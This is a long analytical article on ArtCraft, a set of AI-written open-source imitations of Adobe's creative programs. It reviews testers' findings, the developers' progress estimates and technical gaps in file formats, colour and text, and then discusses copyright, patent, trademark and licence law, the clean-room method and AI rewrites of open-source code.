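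| LightCraft | Sony raw files after an update, exposure and colour, lens corrections, fast export | Nikon raw files in October, folder import before the update, arrow keys on sliders | Downes (8 Oct), Brennan (30 Nov) | Hobby photographers |
| VectorCraft | Ordinary drawing jobs | Less suitable where a client needs Adobe's own format | Popular AI (13 Oct) | Hobbyists, and some professionals working alone |
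| PdfCraft | Everyday PDF tasks | Little reported | McHenry's Lair (12 Oct), Popular AI (13 Oct) | Occasional users; little tested |
| DesignCraft | Familiar commands, fonts after an update | Hex codes, central tasks of professional layout | Tedium (8 Oct), Popular AI (13 Oct) | Hobbyists |
| EffectCraft | Many familiar commands | Central tasks of professional animation | Popular AI (13 Oct) | Professionals, as a warning; little tested |
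| FilmCraft | Little reported | Not ready to replace Premiere | McHenry's Lair (12 Oct), Creative Bloq (13 Oct) | Little tested |

### Why the verdicts differ

AppleInsider and Creative Bloq judged the programs by different standards, and their headlines differed accordingly. AppleInsider's *There's a vibe-coded Adobe Creative Suite clone, and it's pretty good* (2026) appeared on 11 October, and two days later Creative Bloq ran a headline about "some big problems". AppleInsider presented the programs as a way for Mac users to save money, while adding that there were "some nuances". Many working designers read Creative Bloq, and Foley judged the programs as replacements for the software those designers already use.

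Foley liked that the programs were easy to install and required no account. But he began his article with Affinity, a program from the design company Canva that can do most of what Photoshop and Illustrator do. Affinity is also free, so ArtCraft's price is no great advantage over it. Pearl compared PhotoCraft with Photopea and GIMP, so the program could please him and still disappoint a designer who has Affinity.

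What testers found also depended on how much they used the programs. Suppose that one command in a hundred misbehaves, at random. Someone who needs ten commands to make a party invitation has a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of seeing no faults. A retoucher who gives 300 commands in a working day has only a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰). Real faults are less evenly spread, and a retoucher who relied on Free Transform would have met its fault every day. Even so, an occasional user and a professional can both describe the same version accurately and reach opposite conclusions.

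Popular AI said that ArtCraft could "not yet" replace Adobe's programs for most professionals, but that some of the collection was already useful. ArtCraft's developers do not dispute that it falls short for most professionals. They put PhotoCraft's readiness for real work at about 45 per cent, a figure that InfoQ also reports. Popular AI says its own tests broadly matched the developers' ranking of their programs.

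### How much weight the tests can bear

The programs were changing faster than anyone could review them. McHenry's Lair published its impressions of PhotoCraft 0.7.0 on 12 October, and by the next day the current version was 0.8.2. ArtCraft also released new versions of several other programs on 12 October. It may have fixed Free Transform within days of Pearl's article, and Downes's Nikon files may open by now. Smith and Brennan each ran into a serious fault that an update fixed immediately. Such quick fixes are encouraging for a hobbyist, but a studio in the middle of a job would worry that the next update might break something that had been working.

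The October reviewers could not have used the programs for much more than two weeks, because the programs had not been public for longer. Some faults take longer to appear. A program may slow down after eight hours of use or damage one file in a thousand, and someone who pastes a single face onto a painting will almost certainly miss such faults. Popular AI gives the example of a brush that draws correctly but feels terrible under sustained use. The existing tests are therefore least useful to working professionals, who would lose the most from these faults.

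The testers also used different computers. Smith used Linux, Brennan a Mac, and Paris (2026), in *One dev is recreating 7 Adobe apps with AI*, a MacBook. PhotoCraft uses different graphics systems on different computers, so a fault on one may not appear on another. This makes it hard to tell whether two testers disagree about a program or saw it behave differently.

A failure in a short test is more informative than a success. Downes's failure to open his Nikon files showed a real gap in that version, however little time he had spent on it, while Pearl's successful face swap showed only that one way of using the program worked. Complaints from ordinary users, of which Pearl mentions "tons and tons" besides his own, are weaker evidence than either test because people who have no trouble rarely write about it. But Popular AI later reproduced the main kinds of problem that early users had described,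 including uneven speed, unfinished professional functions and trouble exchanging files with other programs. That makes it unlikely that the complaints came mostly from faulty computers or from people who disliked AI.

Popular AI advises readers to test copies of their own projects before they cancel a subscription. For a designer, the most useful test would be to spend a few minutes editing a copy of a real PSD file in PhotoCraft, saving it and opening the result in Photoshop.

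## How far the programs are from matching Adobe's

In October, the testers found gaps that Thomas had already promised to close. TechSpot reports that he wrote on Reddit, "We're going to reach 100% parity within a month." Parity means that an imitation does everything the original program does. Tom's Hardware found the same target for the whole collection in the post for Creative Cloud users.

In his more cautious comments on Hacker News, Thomas said that 99 per cent parity would take months rather than years. Extending the schedule from one month to several matters more than lowering the target from 100 to 99 per cent, but the lower target also makes the goal easier, because the last 1 per cent of a mature program tends to consist of rarely used functions that take as long to build as popular ones.

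| When, in 2026 | Where | Statement or estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of October | Reddit | 100% parity within a month | TechSpot, Tom's Hardware, InfoQ |
| By 7 October | Hacker News | "Not anywhere close to ready"; 99% parity in months, not years | InfoQ, TechSpot |
| By 13 October | PhotoCraft's GitHub pages | About 45% ready for professional work | Popular AI |
| Later in October | Project roadmap | 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours from full parity | InfoQ |
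| Third week of November | Conference talk | Photoshop copy past 60% feature parity | Neely |
| By 25 November | GitHub | About 76% on breadth of features, 46% on professional readiness | Neely |

### What the percentages measure

InfoQ reports both the 45 per cent and the agent-hours as figures for the project. But Popular AI links the 45 per cent to a roadmap in PhotoCraft's own files and mentions separate assessments for the other programs, so the percentage describes PhotoCraft alone. The agent-hours come from the same roadmap and most likely cover only PhotoCraft too, whereas the promise on Reddit covered seven programs.

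ArtCraft's developers used to estimate PhotoCraft's progress mainly by how many of Photoshop's features it had. After people started using the programs, the developers began to rate readiness for real work separately, and that score was much lower. Popular AI thinks the change was right, because a command can exist and still behave differently from Adobe's.

If both November scores were shares of the same 100 commands, PhotoCraft would have 76 of them, but a user could depend on only 46. The other 30 it has would sometimes fail. The scores are the developers' own judgements, however, and may not correspond so directly to commands. Popular AI suggests reading them as a warning of how risky it would be to switch. It is unclear what Thomas counted to reach 60 per cent, which lies between the two scores.

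### The arithmetic of agent-hours

An agent-hour is one hour of work by one coding agent. A single agent that ran day and night would need between three and six months to finish the work on the roadmap:

2,300 ÷ 24 ≈ 96 days

4,100 ÷ 24 ≈ 171 days

One agent can work 720 hours in 30 days. Dividing the two estimates by 720 gives 3.2 and 5.7, so four to six agents could finish PhotoCraft in a month. If each of the other six programs needed as much work, the whole collection would take 23 to 40 agents. A small company can run that many, so keeping the promise was possible in theory.

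The calculation assumes that the work can be split among agents working at the same time. Some of it can, since one agent can add a filter while another repairs the text tool. But every filter depends on how the program stores layers and colours. If an agent changes that part, the others have to wait or redo some of their work. If a fifth of the 4,100 hours has to happen in sequence, that part alone takes 820 hours, or 34 days, however many agents there are. If only a tenth does, the work can still be finished in a month, but with 12 agents instead of six.

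The estimate also depends on having a complete list of what is missing. Developers usually discover more gaps as they fill the known ones. If they find three new tasks for every ten they finish, including the new ones, 4,100 hours grow to about 5,900. If they find eight, the total is 20,500. ArtCraft's list was probably incomplete, because its developers lowered their own assessment after outsiders used the programs.

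Finally, somebody has to check the results. If each hour of an agent's work takes a person 15 minutes to check, the roadmap would require 575 to 1,025 hours of checking, or about four to six weeks for a team of four spending 40 hours a week each on checking alone. Outside contributors can share this work, and agents can do much of it where they have a reliable reference. Checking is harder where a wrong result looks right on the screen, which often happens with layered files, print colours, raw photographs and long texts.

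### Reading and writing PSD files

A PSD file begins with the picture's size and the way it represents colour. The layers follow, each with its pixels, position, opacity and blend mode, which is the rule for mixing it with the layers below. Labelled blocks hold further properties, and each block includes its length so that a program can skip any it does not recognise. An image editor has to turn all this into an editable document and, after the edit, write a file from which Photoshop can rebuild the same document.

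Even a simple property can cause trouble. Photoshop has two sliders that make a layer more transparent, Opacity and Fill. With most blend modes they have the same effect on the layer's pixels, but with eight of them they do not. One of the eight is Linear Dodge, which adds the brightness of the layer to that of the background, up to a maximum of 1. Take a background of 0.6 and a layer of 0.8:

- With Opacity at 50 per cent, Photoshop first adds the two, which gives the maximum of 1. It then mixes that half and half with the background: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8, a light grey.
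- With Fill at 50 per cent, it halves the layer before adding: 0.6 + ½ × 0.8 = 1, pure white.

A copy in which the sliders did the same thing would pass most tests but would turn a white glow grey in a client's poster.

Text is harder because a PSD file stores it twice, as editable words and as a picture of those words. The picture lets a program display the text without having the font. Suppose a designer changes "Summer sale" to "Winter sale" in a program that updates only the picture. The file may look correct when the client opens it in Photoshop, but "Summer sale" may come back when the client clicks on the text to change its size.

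ArtCraft's round-trip test would catch neither mistake, because it involves no editing. If ArtCraft gave agents a copy of Photoshop to check the results with, they could run a stricter test thousands of times, making one edit to each file.

### Colour for screens and for print

The same numbers in a picture file can represent different colours. Full-strength green, for example, is more vivid in Adobe RGB, which many photographers use, than in sRGB, the usual standard for screens. A file can therefore carry an ICC profile, a standard table or formula that links its numbers to colours as people see them. The editor combines this profile with one for the screen or printing press to work out which numbers will produce the same colours there. If it ignores the profile of an Adobe RGB photograph, the whole picture looks slightly dull, but people will notice only if they know what it should look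 like.

Print adds another difficulty because screens mix red, green and blue light, while most presses use cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink (CMYK). Many mixtures of the four inks can produce the same colour, and the choice of mixture affects how much ink lands on the paper, how quickly it dries and how sharp small details are.

An editor that converts a page to red, green and blue and back again can spoil black text. A designer normally prints such text with 100 per cent black ink and nothing else, but the conversion loses the information that the text used only one ink. With the profile that Photoshop long used by default for American presses, black becomes 75 per cent cyan, 68 magenta, 67 yellow and 90 black. The four inks never line up perfectly on paper, so small letters get coloured fringes. The text looks black on the screen either way, so the designer may not notice the problem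 until it has been printed.

ArtCraft lists CMYK, ICC colour management and soft proofing, which imitates the printed result on the screen, among PhotoCraft's features. These are the right functions to have, and a script could compare their ink percentages with Photoshop's for thousands of colours. In that respect, colour suits agents better than the feel of a brush does. The brochure problem would still need its own test, because the mistake is converting the text at all, even if each conversion is correct.

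### Raw files from many cameras

Each point on a camera's sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. A raw file contains these measurements, usually compressed, along with information about the camera and its settings. A program like LightCraft has to unpack the measurements, correct them for the particular sensor, estimate the two missing colours at every point and adjust the result to look natural.

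The corrections differ from one camera to another. Many sensors, for instance, give a reading above zero in complete darkness, which the program must subtract. Suppose that a camera's readings go up to 16,383, darkness reads 512 and a deep shadow reads 600. The shadow's true brightness is

(600 − 512) ÷ (16,383 − 512) ≈ 0.6 per cent of the maximum.

A program that treated zero as black would get 600 ÷ 16,383, or about 3.7 per cent, which is more than six times the correct brightness. The shadows would look milky, and often purple because the program amplifies red and blue more than green when it corrects for the colour of the light. The bright parts would hardly change, so a tester using a sunny landscape could miss the fault.

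A program may be able to read some files in a raw format but not others. Nikon's NEF files can use several kinds of compression, and many Fujifilm cameras arrange their colour filters in an unusual pattern. Cameras usually store a JPG preview inside the raw file. LightCraft gave Downes this JPG to edit, so it could probably read the outer structure of his NEF files but not the sensor data.

Support for raw files is still one of the easier gaps to close. Volunteers have spent decades working out raw formats, and their open-source code can read files from hundreds of cameras. Adobe also offers a free converter that turns many raw formats into DNG, whose specification it publishes. However, developers have to keep adding support as new cameras come out.

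Matching Lightroom's adjustments is harder than opening the files. The XMP files that Brennan had LightCraft save record the user's settings, such as Highlights at −40, but not the resulting picture. Adobe has not published the formula behind that slider, so two programs can read the same number and render the same photo differently. For a photographer with ten years of edited pictures, a small difference in every picture could be worse than a few files that fail to open.

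### Text and fonts

A page-layout program has to work out an exact position for every letter from the text, the fonts and the shape of the column. It first chooses the letter shapes. An f followed by an i may become a single joined shape, and Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours. The program then adjusts the space between particular pairs of letters, such as A and V, and decides where each line ends and which words to hyphenate.

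Very small errors in letter width add up. If each letter in a line of 60 is a hundredth of a point too wide (a point is 1/72 of an inch), the line comes out 0.6 points too long, or a fifth of a millimetre. If the original line had only half a point to spare, its last word moves to the next line. This can add a line to the paragraph and push the rest of the text down. A book of 320 pages fills exactly 20 printed sheets of 16 pages each. If its text becomes 1 per cent longer, it needs 323 pages and a twenty-first sheet.

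Developers can get the letter shapes and spacing from free, well-tested code, but line breaks are harder to match. InDesign's usual method weighs many possible breaks for a whole paragraph and picks the combination with the most even spacing, so changing a word near the end can move a break near the beginning. Adobe does not publish exactly how InDesign weighs them. A copy could use an equally good method and still break a tenth of the lines differently. That would not matter for a new magazine, but it could ruin a reprint of an old one.

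*Crafting Apps*, ArtCraft's page about its first seven programs, shows an article in DesignCraft running through three linked columns and wrapping around a quotation. The main layout functions therefore existed early on. The picture cannot show whether an InDesign document would keep its line breaks when opened in DesignCraft.

### Plug-ins, shared projects and long sessions

Even if PhotoCraft matched every command in Photoshop, it might still be unable to replace it in a studio. Many retouchers rely on plug-ins, small programs from other companies that run inside Photoshop and do jobs such as smoothing skin or removing noise. A plug-in calls dozens of Photoshop's internal functions by name and depends on getting exact results from them. To run existing plug-ins, PhotoCraft would have to reproduce those functions too, even though users never see them.

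ArtCraft offers a different way to extend its programs. Users can control them with typed commands, and AI agents can control them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A studio could use this to resize a thousand product photographs overnight. Tools built this way may eventually replace some plug-ins, but for now a retoucher who needs a particular Photoshop plug-in still has to use Photoshop.

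Shared projects cause a similar problem. A video project file lists the clips and records every cut, effect and sound level, but doesn't contain the video itself. If one editor at a company works in FilmCraft and the rest use Premiere, FilmCraft has to read and write Premiere's project files, for which Adobe publishes no specification comparable to the one for PSD. Creative Cloud programs also work together, so a change to a title in After Effects appears in Premiere without a new export. That makes it harder to replace one Adobe program at a time.

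Professionals also keep their programs open all day. Suppose an editor fails to release one megabyte of memory after each brush stroke. A tester who makes 50 strokes won't notice, but a retoucher who makes 5,000 in a day will lose about five gigabytes, and the program may slow down or crash. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, but it allows this one. ArtCraft's agents have an advantage over human testers in finding such leaks, because they can make 5,000 strokes by command every night and then measure how much memory the program is using.

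### After the promised month

The month Thomas had given himself ended in the first week of November. About two weeks later, according to Neely, he told the conference audience that the Photoshop copy, which had received the most attention of the programs, had passed 60 per cent feature parity. By his own count, he had missed his target for that program by a wide margin.

PhotoCraft's developers put its readiness score at around 45 per cent in mid-October and 46 per cent in late November. At that rate, the remaining 54 points would take more than six years. That forecast is surely too pessimistic, since both figures are rough and the second may have been out of date when Neely quoted it. The developers may also have found new faults about as fast as they fixed old ones, in which case the program improved more than its score did.

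Five agents working nonstop for the five weeks after InfoQ's report would have put in 4,200 agent-hours, slightly more than the roadmap's highest estimate, but PhotoCraft was still far from parity by then. Either ArtCraft used far fewer agents on it than the promise required, or the estimate was much too low. The first explanation is plausible because the company was also adding new programs, each of which needs its own repairs.

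Version numbers are a poor guide to ArtCraft's progress. Popular AI reports that by 13 October VectorCraft had reached version 0.10.0 and EffectCraft 0.9.2. These numbers count releases, so 0.10 comes after 0.9, and 0.9 does not mean that a program is 90% finished. EffectCraft had a higher number than PhotoCraft at the time, although Popular AI found that EffectCraft failed at central professional tasks. The company describes PhotoCraft more modestly, as an "early alpha", and had not changed that label since the launch.

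Individual programs improved. By the end of November, LightCraft was usable for at least one experienced Lightroom user, Brennan, which is fast progress for software two months old. Downes had written on 8 October that parity might take more than a month, "maybe even a year". Ordinary photo editing may get there sooner than that, but support for old InDesign documents and Photoshop plug-ins could easily take longer.

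## Whether the imitation is lawful

US law allows anyone to write a program that does what Photoshop does, as long as they don't copy Adobe's code or artwork, use methods covered by Adobe's patents, or suggest that the program comes from Adobe. Adobe's customers have also agreed to terms that forbid some things the law would otherwise allow. If ArtCraft worked as it says it did, PhotoCraft looks fairly safe on copyright and trademarks. Patents and Adobe's licence terms are the larger risks.

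### ArtCraft's claim and Adobe's silence

ArtCraft calls PhotoCraft a clean-room reimplementation and says it took no code or images from Adobe, according to *PhotoCraft, il clone open source di Photoshop scritto quasi tutto dall'AI* (skariko, 2026), a post on an Italian blog about free software. Outsiders can compare the images, but only Adobe can compare the code, because no one else has Photoshop's source code.

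Some people called the release piracy, and Tom's Hardware put the accusation in its headline on 8 October. Piracy of Adobe's software usually means sharing copies of its programs, and nobody has shown that ArtCraft did that. TechSpot raised a more serious worry the same day, that the programs might imitate Adobe's a little too closely.

By 5 December 2026, two months after the release, Adobe was not known to have commented on ArtCraft or taken legal action against it. This is weak evidence that Adobe thinks it has no case, because a copyright owner generally has three years to sue and a patent owner can claim damages for the previous six years.

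Adobe could rely on several kinds of legal right, which differ in how long they last and in whether having developed ArtCraft independently would be a defence.

| Right | What it could cover | How long it lasts | Does independent work help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Code, artwork, help texts | 95 years from publication, for most work by a company's employees | Yes, it is a complete defence |
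| Utility patent | A new method, such as a way of filling a hole in a picture | Usually 20 years from filing | No |
| Design patent | The ornamental look of a screen or icon | 15 years from grant | No |
| Trademark | Names, logos and other signs of who made a product | As long as the owner uses it | No, the test is whether buyers are confused |
| Licence terms | Whatever the customer agreed to | As long as the agreement binds | Only for people who never agreed |

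### Menus and commands

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a dispute over a book that explained a system of bookkeeping. Selden's copyright stopped others from reprinting his explanation, but anyone could use his system to keep accounts. Congress later wrote the rule into the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation".

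*Lotus v. Borland* applied the rule to menus. Lotus made 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet program of the 1980s. Its rival Borland wanted people who knew 1-2-3 to find Quattro Pro familiar, so it copied all 469 menu commands and their arrangement but wrote its own code. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Boston held that the menus were a method of operation. It compared them to the buttons on a video recorder, which do more than describe the machine because people use them to work it. One judge added that users had put their own effort into learning the commands, and that a monopoly on the commands would lock them in to Lotus.

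PhotoCraft's menus have the same File, Edit, Image, Layer and Filter headings as Photoshop's. They are close to what Borland copied, and ArtCraft copied them for the same reason. But the Supreme Court split four to four on *Lotus* in 1996, which left the ruling in place without making it a national precedent, and other appeals courts have since criticised the ruling's reasoning.

ArtCraft is in Atlanta, and the appeals court for that region reached a similar result in *Mitek v. Arce* (1996). The case concerned two programs for designing wooden roof trusses, and the judges held that copyright did not protect the older program's menu tree. If Adobe sued in Georgia over the menus alone, it would probably lose.

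### The look of the screen

A complete screen is harder to classify than a list of commands, because some of it is artwork. In *Apple v. Microsoft*, Apple claimed that Windows had copied the look of the Macintosh, including its overlapping windows and icons. Apple listed 189 similarities. A 1985 agreement between the two companies covered 179 of them, and the courts found that copyright protected hardly any of the remaining ten.

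In 1994, the appeals court ruled that the comparison should exclude everything Apple could not own, such as the idea of showing documents as small pictures, and everything Microsoft had permission to use. So little protectable material remained that Apple could win only if the two screens, taken as a whole, were virtually identical. The court in *Mitek* adopted the same standard for claims about a program's overall arrangement.

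ArtCraft has no agreement with Adobe, so it would start in a weaker position than Microsoft did. It also advertises "the menus, shortcuts, panels and tools your hands already know", which would make it hard to deny copying the arrangement. But a toolbar on the left, the picture in the middle and panels on the right are practical choices that many image editors have made. Photopea has closely imitated Photoshop's layout since 2013, and Adobe is not known to have sued it. Adobe's tolerance of Photopea gives ArtCraft no legal right, but it helps ArtCraft argue that the layout has become customary.

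Copyright does protect the icons on the buttons if they are original drawings. Adobe's terms for using its screenshots also forbid putting any part of one into another product's interface. If ArtCraft's agents redrew each icon to match a screenshot of Photoshop's toolbar, the results could be copies even if the agents saved none of Adobe's files. A court would consider that there are few ways to draw a brush or a magnifying glass at that size, but an unusual icon that matched Adobe's line for line would be hard to explain.

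The same applies to the brushes, patterns, colour presets and help texts that come with Photoshop. Adobe has sued over such material before, in a 1990s case against a font seller named King. According to the United States District Court's opinion, Adobe alleged that he had moved every horizontal coordinate in an Adobe font program by the same amount and sold the result as his own. The court ruled for Adobe in 1998. That case does not threaten ArtCraft if all its artwork and settings are original.

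Brookhaven Typesetting Services, which owned page-layout software from the early 1990s, sued Adobe for copying it in InDesign. CreativePro's *Adobe Acquitted of InDesign Copyright Violation* reports that Adobe won twice. If Adobe ever sued over DesignCraft, ArtCraft's lawyers would read Adobe's briefs from that case for arguments.

### Reusing an interface between programs

Programs also have interfaces that users never see, made of the names one piece of software uses to call another. When Google built the Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of these names and their arrangement from Java, a programming language that Oracle later acquired, so that programmers who knew Java could write for Android. Google wrote its own code behind the names.

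In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that copyright covered the code Google had copied, and held by six votes to two that the copying was fair use. Fair use is a defence, and courts assess it by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the harm to the owner's market. The majority stressed that Google had taken only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills to a new kind of device.

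PhotoCraft would need this defence mainly if it copied the function names that Photoshop's plug-ins rely on. Its argument would be weaker than Google's in one respect, because PhotoCraft does the same job as Photoshop on the same computers, while Android put Java on smartphones, where Oracle had no successful product. But PhotoCraft would probably have to copy less than Google did, and a studio's investment in its plug-ins resembles the investment in skills that the Court wanted to respect.

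### Names and icons

Trademark law protects buyers from confusion about who made a product. Adobe's *Photoshop Elements copyright and trademarks and third-party notices* lists "Adobe", the Adobe logo and "Photoshop" among the company's trademarks. PhotoCraft shares only the word "photo" with Photoshop, and any photo editor may use that word. The names in ArtCraft's collection all end in "Craft". VectorCraft has no word in common with Illustrator, nor does FilmCraft with Premiere.

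Adobe's program icons are coloured squares with two letters, such as Ps for Photoshop. ArtCraft's icons probably look rather different, since the first thing Smith of Tedium saw when he joined the project's chat server was two people arguing about whether the icons represented furries (animal characters with human traits).

ArtCraft may also truthfully say what its programs imitate. In *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), a federal appeals court allowed the seller of a cheap perfume to advertise it as a copy of Chanel No. 5, as long as the claim was true and nobody would think Chanel had made it. Thomas's boast on Reddit about recreating seven of Adobe's top programs is allowed under that rule. People who download PhotoCraft to get away from Adobe are unlikely to think Adobe made it.

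A product's appearance can act as a trademark, but only if the features in question are not useful. ArtCraft's slogan about what "your hands already know" helps its legal case. If designers work faster because the panels are where they expect them, the arrangement is useful, and trademark law allows competitors to copy it.

### Patents

A patent covers a method even when someone else thinks of it independently. The owner does not have to show that ArtCraft copied anything or knew of the patent, and it makes no difference that the programs are free. The clean-room method therefore offers no protection against patents.

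Adobe has used a patent against a rival's interface before. In 2000 it sued Macromedia, the maker of the animation program Flash, over tabbed palettes, small panels that users can stack and bring forward by clicking a tab. A jury in Delaware awarded Adobe $2.8 million in May 2002. About a week later, another jury found that Adobe had infringed Macromedia's patents and awarded Macromedia $4.9 million. The companies settled that summer, and in 2005 Adobe bought Macromedia.

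This case is the closest to a fight between Adobe and ArtCraft over the look of a program, but Adobe can no longer use the patent against PhotoCraft. It expired in June 2014, 20 years after Adobe applied for it. Most of what was patented in older versions of Photoshop is now free to use for the same reason. In the United States, an inventor has to apply for a patent within a year of first selling the invention. Photoshop CS2 came out in the spring of 2005, so Adobe had until the spring of 2006 to apply for patents on its new features. Those patents had generally expired by the spring of 2026, though delays at the patent office can extend some of them.

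Newer functions carry a greater patent risk. Content-Aware Fill, which removes an object and invents a plausible background, arrived in 2010 and drew on a method called PatchMatch that Adobe has patented. Patents from those years run until about 2030. Many other methods can do the same job, but an AI agent told to match Photoshop's results may well pick the published method that Photoshop uses. ArtCraft would have to search the patents function by function to find out whether this happened, and it is not known to have done so.

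The danger is limited because courts have struck down many software patents since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer is not patentable. ArtCraft could also respond to a successful patent claim by removing or rewriting one function, whereas a copyright claim might affect code throughout a program. However, Macromedia had its own patents with which to countersue. A four-person company would probably have none, and just defending a patent case can cost millions of dollars.

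### Adobe's licence terms

Leong writes that Thomas used AI to "reverse-engineer" Adobe's programs. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a product works by studying it, and US law generally permits it. In *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court called it a fair and honest way to learn a trade secret. A company can still ask its customers to give up that right.

Some software licences explicitly restrict imitation. PixelGenius' *FREEWARE END-USER LICENSE AGREEMENT* prohibits attempts to reverse-engineer, copy or clone the program. Adobe's general terms of use forbid customers to reverse-engineer its software, and they extend the term to monitoring an application's inputs and outputs. On a literal reading, that includes feathering a selection in Photoshop and recording the shades of grey so that a copy can match them.

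*SAS Institute v. World Programming* shows how much such a clause can matter. SAS sells a statistics program. World Programming, a small British company, wrote a cheaper one that did the same things, working from SAS's manuals and the behaviour of a licensed copy, without seeing the source code. SAS sued for copyright infringement and lost, first in Britain and then in a Texas case, in which an appeals court ruled against it in 2023. But the licence banned reverse engineering, and World Programming had clicked to accept it. In 2017 an American appeals court upheld a $79 million judgment against the company. That was triple the calculated damages of about $26 million, because the courts also found that World Programming had obtained the licence by fraud.

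That case is closer to ArtCraft's method than the one over tabbed palettes. Giving its programs away would not necessarily help ArtCraft. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), another appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering against volunteers who had written a free, open-source replacement for the online service of the games company Blizzard.

Adobe would have to show that somebody at ArtCraft agreed to its terms and then broke them. The agreement may be easy to show, because Thomas says he ran into Adobe's cancellation fee more than once, which means he was a subscriber. Whether anyone broke the terms depends on facts that are not public. Adobe would have a weak case if the agents worked only from manuals, tutorials and Claude's general knowledge. Comparing PhotoCraft's output with that of a subscribed copy of Photoshop would have improved the imitation, but it would also give Adobe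 its best evidence. Many of the hundreds of outside contributors presumably subscribe to Photoshop too, and so have agreed to the same terms.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a contract claim would not stop strangers from using or sharing the finished code. Some US courts also refuse to enforce terms that merely extend copyright beyond what Congress allowed. European Union law voids any licence term that forbids a lawful user to observe, study or test how a program works.

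### The clean room, from IBM to Claude

The clean-room method became famous through the BIOS of IBM's personal computer, the built-in program that starts the machine and connects other software to its hardware. In the early 1980s, other companies wanted to make computers that ran the same software as IBM's, but IBM held the copyright on the BIOS. IBM accused two of these companies, Eagle and Corona, of copying it. Both settled in 1984 and agreed to replace the code.

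Phoenix Technologies avoided that fate by dividing its engineers into two teams. Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore* describes how one team took IBM's code apart and wrote a specification of what it did, while the other wrote a new BIOS from the specification alone, without ever seeing the code. Phoenix gave the second job to a programmer who had never worked with the Intel chips in IBM's computer, so he could not reproduce similar code from memory. IBM never sued Phoenix, which sold its BIOS to makers of compatible computers, and these machines soon flooded the market.

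The clean-room method is a way of collecting evidence. In *How to check copyright?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, farnz (2025) points out that no statute mentions it. Copyright infringement requires copying, and someone who has never seen a work cannot have copied it, however similar the result. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a federal court used a clean-room program as evidence. NEC's lawyers had an engineer write code for a chip without seeing Intel's code. The result was similar to the code in dispute, which suggested that the similarities came from the requirements of the task.

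ArtCraft says that nobody took Photoshop apart, so it did not need the first of Phoenix's teams and was in that respect more careful than Phoenix. The difficulty is with Claude, which took the place of the second team. Unlike the programmer Phoenix hired, Claude has read an enormous amount of other people's code, and nobody outside Anthropic can list what that code included.

Adobe's current source code is secret, so Claude is very unlikely to have learned from it. But in 2013 the Computer History Museum, with Adobe's permission, published the code of the first Photoshop, about 128,000 lines written mostly in Pascal. Copies have circulated on the internet, and Claude may well have read one. Code from 1990 would be of little use in a modern Rust program, and Claude is unlikely to have accidentally copied more than a few lines. Still, the purpose of a clean room is to prove that whoever writes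 the new code has never seen the original, and the ArtCraft project cannot prove that about Claude.

ArtCraft's greater legal risk may come from other free programs. GIMP, Krita, Inkscape, Scribus and darktable do much of what ArtCraft's programs do, and all of their code is public. Their copyleft licences let anyone reuse the code, but anyone who passes on the result must do so under the same terms. If Claude reproduced a passage of GIMP in PhotoCraft, ArtCraft would have no right to release it under a looser licence. Translating the passage from C into Rust would not necessarily solve the problem, because copyright covers translations too. If one line in a thousand were copied this way, the seven programs would contain 3,500 such lines.

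Copying can infringe copyright even when it is unintentional. In 1976 a court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". A developer is in a similar position if a model repeats code from its training data and nobody notices. As farnz says, a developer whose model was trained on the original can no longer claim not to have had access to it. The developer can still argue that the similar passages express only an idea, or that they are too slight to count. With code that is often a good argument, because there may be only one sensible way to blur a row of pixels.

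On balance, the clean-room claim is a stronger defense against Adobe than against other copyright holders. ArtCraft's developers could strengthen the claim by searching their code for matches with the public code of similar programs and publishing the results.

### AI rewrites of open-source code

ArtCraft used AI to turn closed software into open software, and in the same year others used AI to do the reverse. 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* describes Malus.sh, a website that, for a small fee, recreates an open-source program without the original's licence. A buyer could sell the new version without crediting the people who wrote the original.

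Malus is a satire, but it is also a working service. Dylan Ayrey, who founded the security company Truffle Security, made it with Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations Development Programme. PC Gamer's *In the long list of awful things AI might lead to* quotes their promise of "legally distinct code with corporate-friendly licensing" and reports that they justify it with the line of cases that began with *Baker v. Selden*. Nolan told 404 Media, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, that they set up a real company that takes payments because he feared open-source developers would dismiss a mere joke, as they had largely dismissed his research.

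In *Malus*, Heather Meeker, a lawyer known for her work on open-source licences, calls the website fake and argues that no real company would be foolish enough to describe its product as "legally distinct". She has heard people predict the death of open source with every new technology, and she rejects the prediction about AI too, though she accepts some of the facts behind it. If 404 Media is right that the service delivers what it sells, she was wrong to call it fake. Her legal point still holds, because a seller's assurance that code is distinct does not make it so, and a buyer who relied on it could still be sued.

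In March 2026, a dispute arose over chardet, a small Python library that detects which alphabet and encoding a text file uses. Mark Pilgrim had written it and released it under a copyleft licence, then withdrew from public life, as OFB recounts. Others maintained it for a decade and a half. One of them, Dan Blanchard, then had Claude rewrite it from scratch and released the new version under the MIT licence, which lets companies use it in closed products. Pilgrim reappeared to object that the maintainers had no right to change the licence.

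Blanchard admitted that his rewrite was not a traditional clean room, since he had worked on the old code for years. He had told Claude to start in an empty folder and not to consult the old source. His main argument was that a code plagiarism detector found that the new version shared little more than 1 per cent of its code with the old one, whereas earlier versions had shared most of their code with each other. Pilgrim's supporters replied that chardet's code was probably in Claude's training data and that Blanchard had certainly read it.

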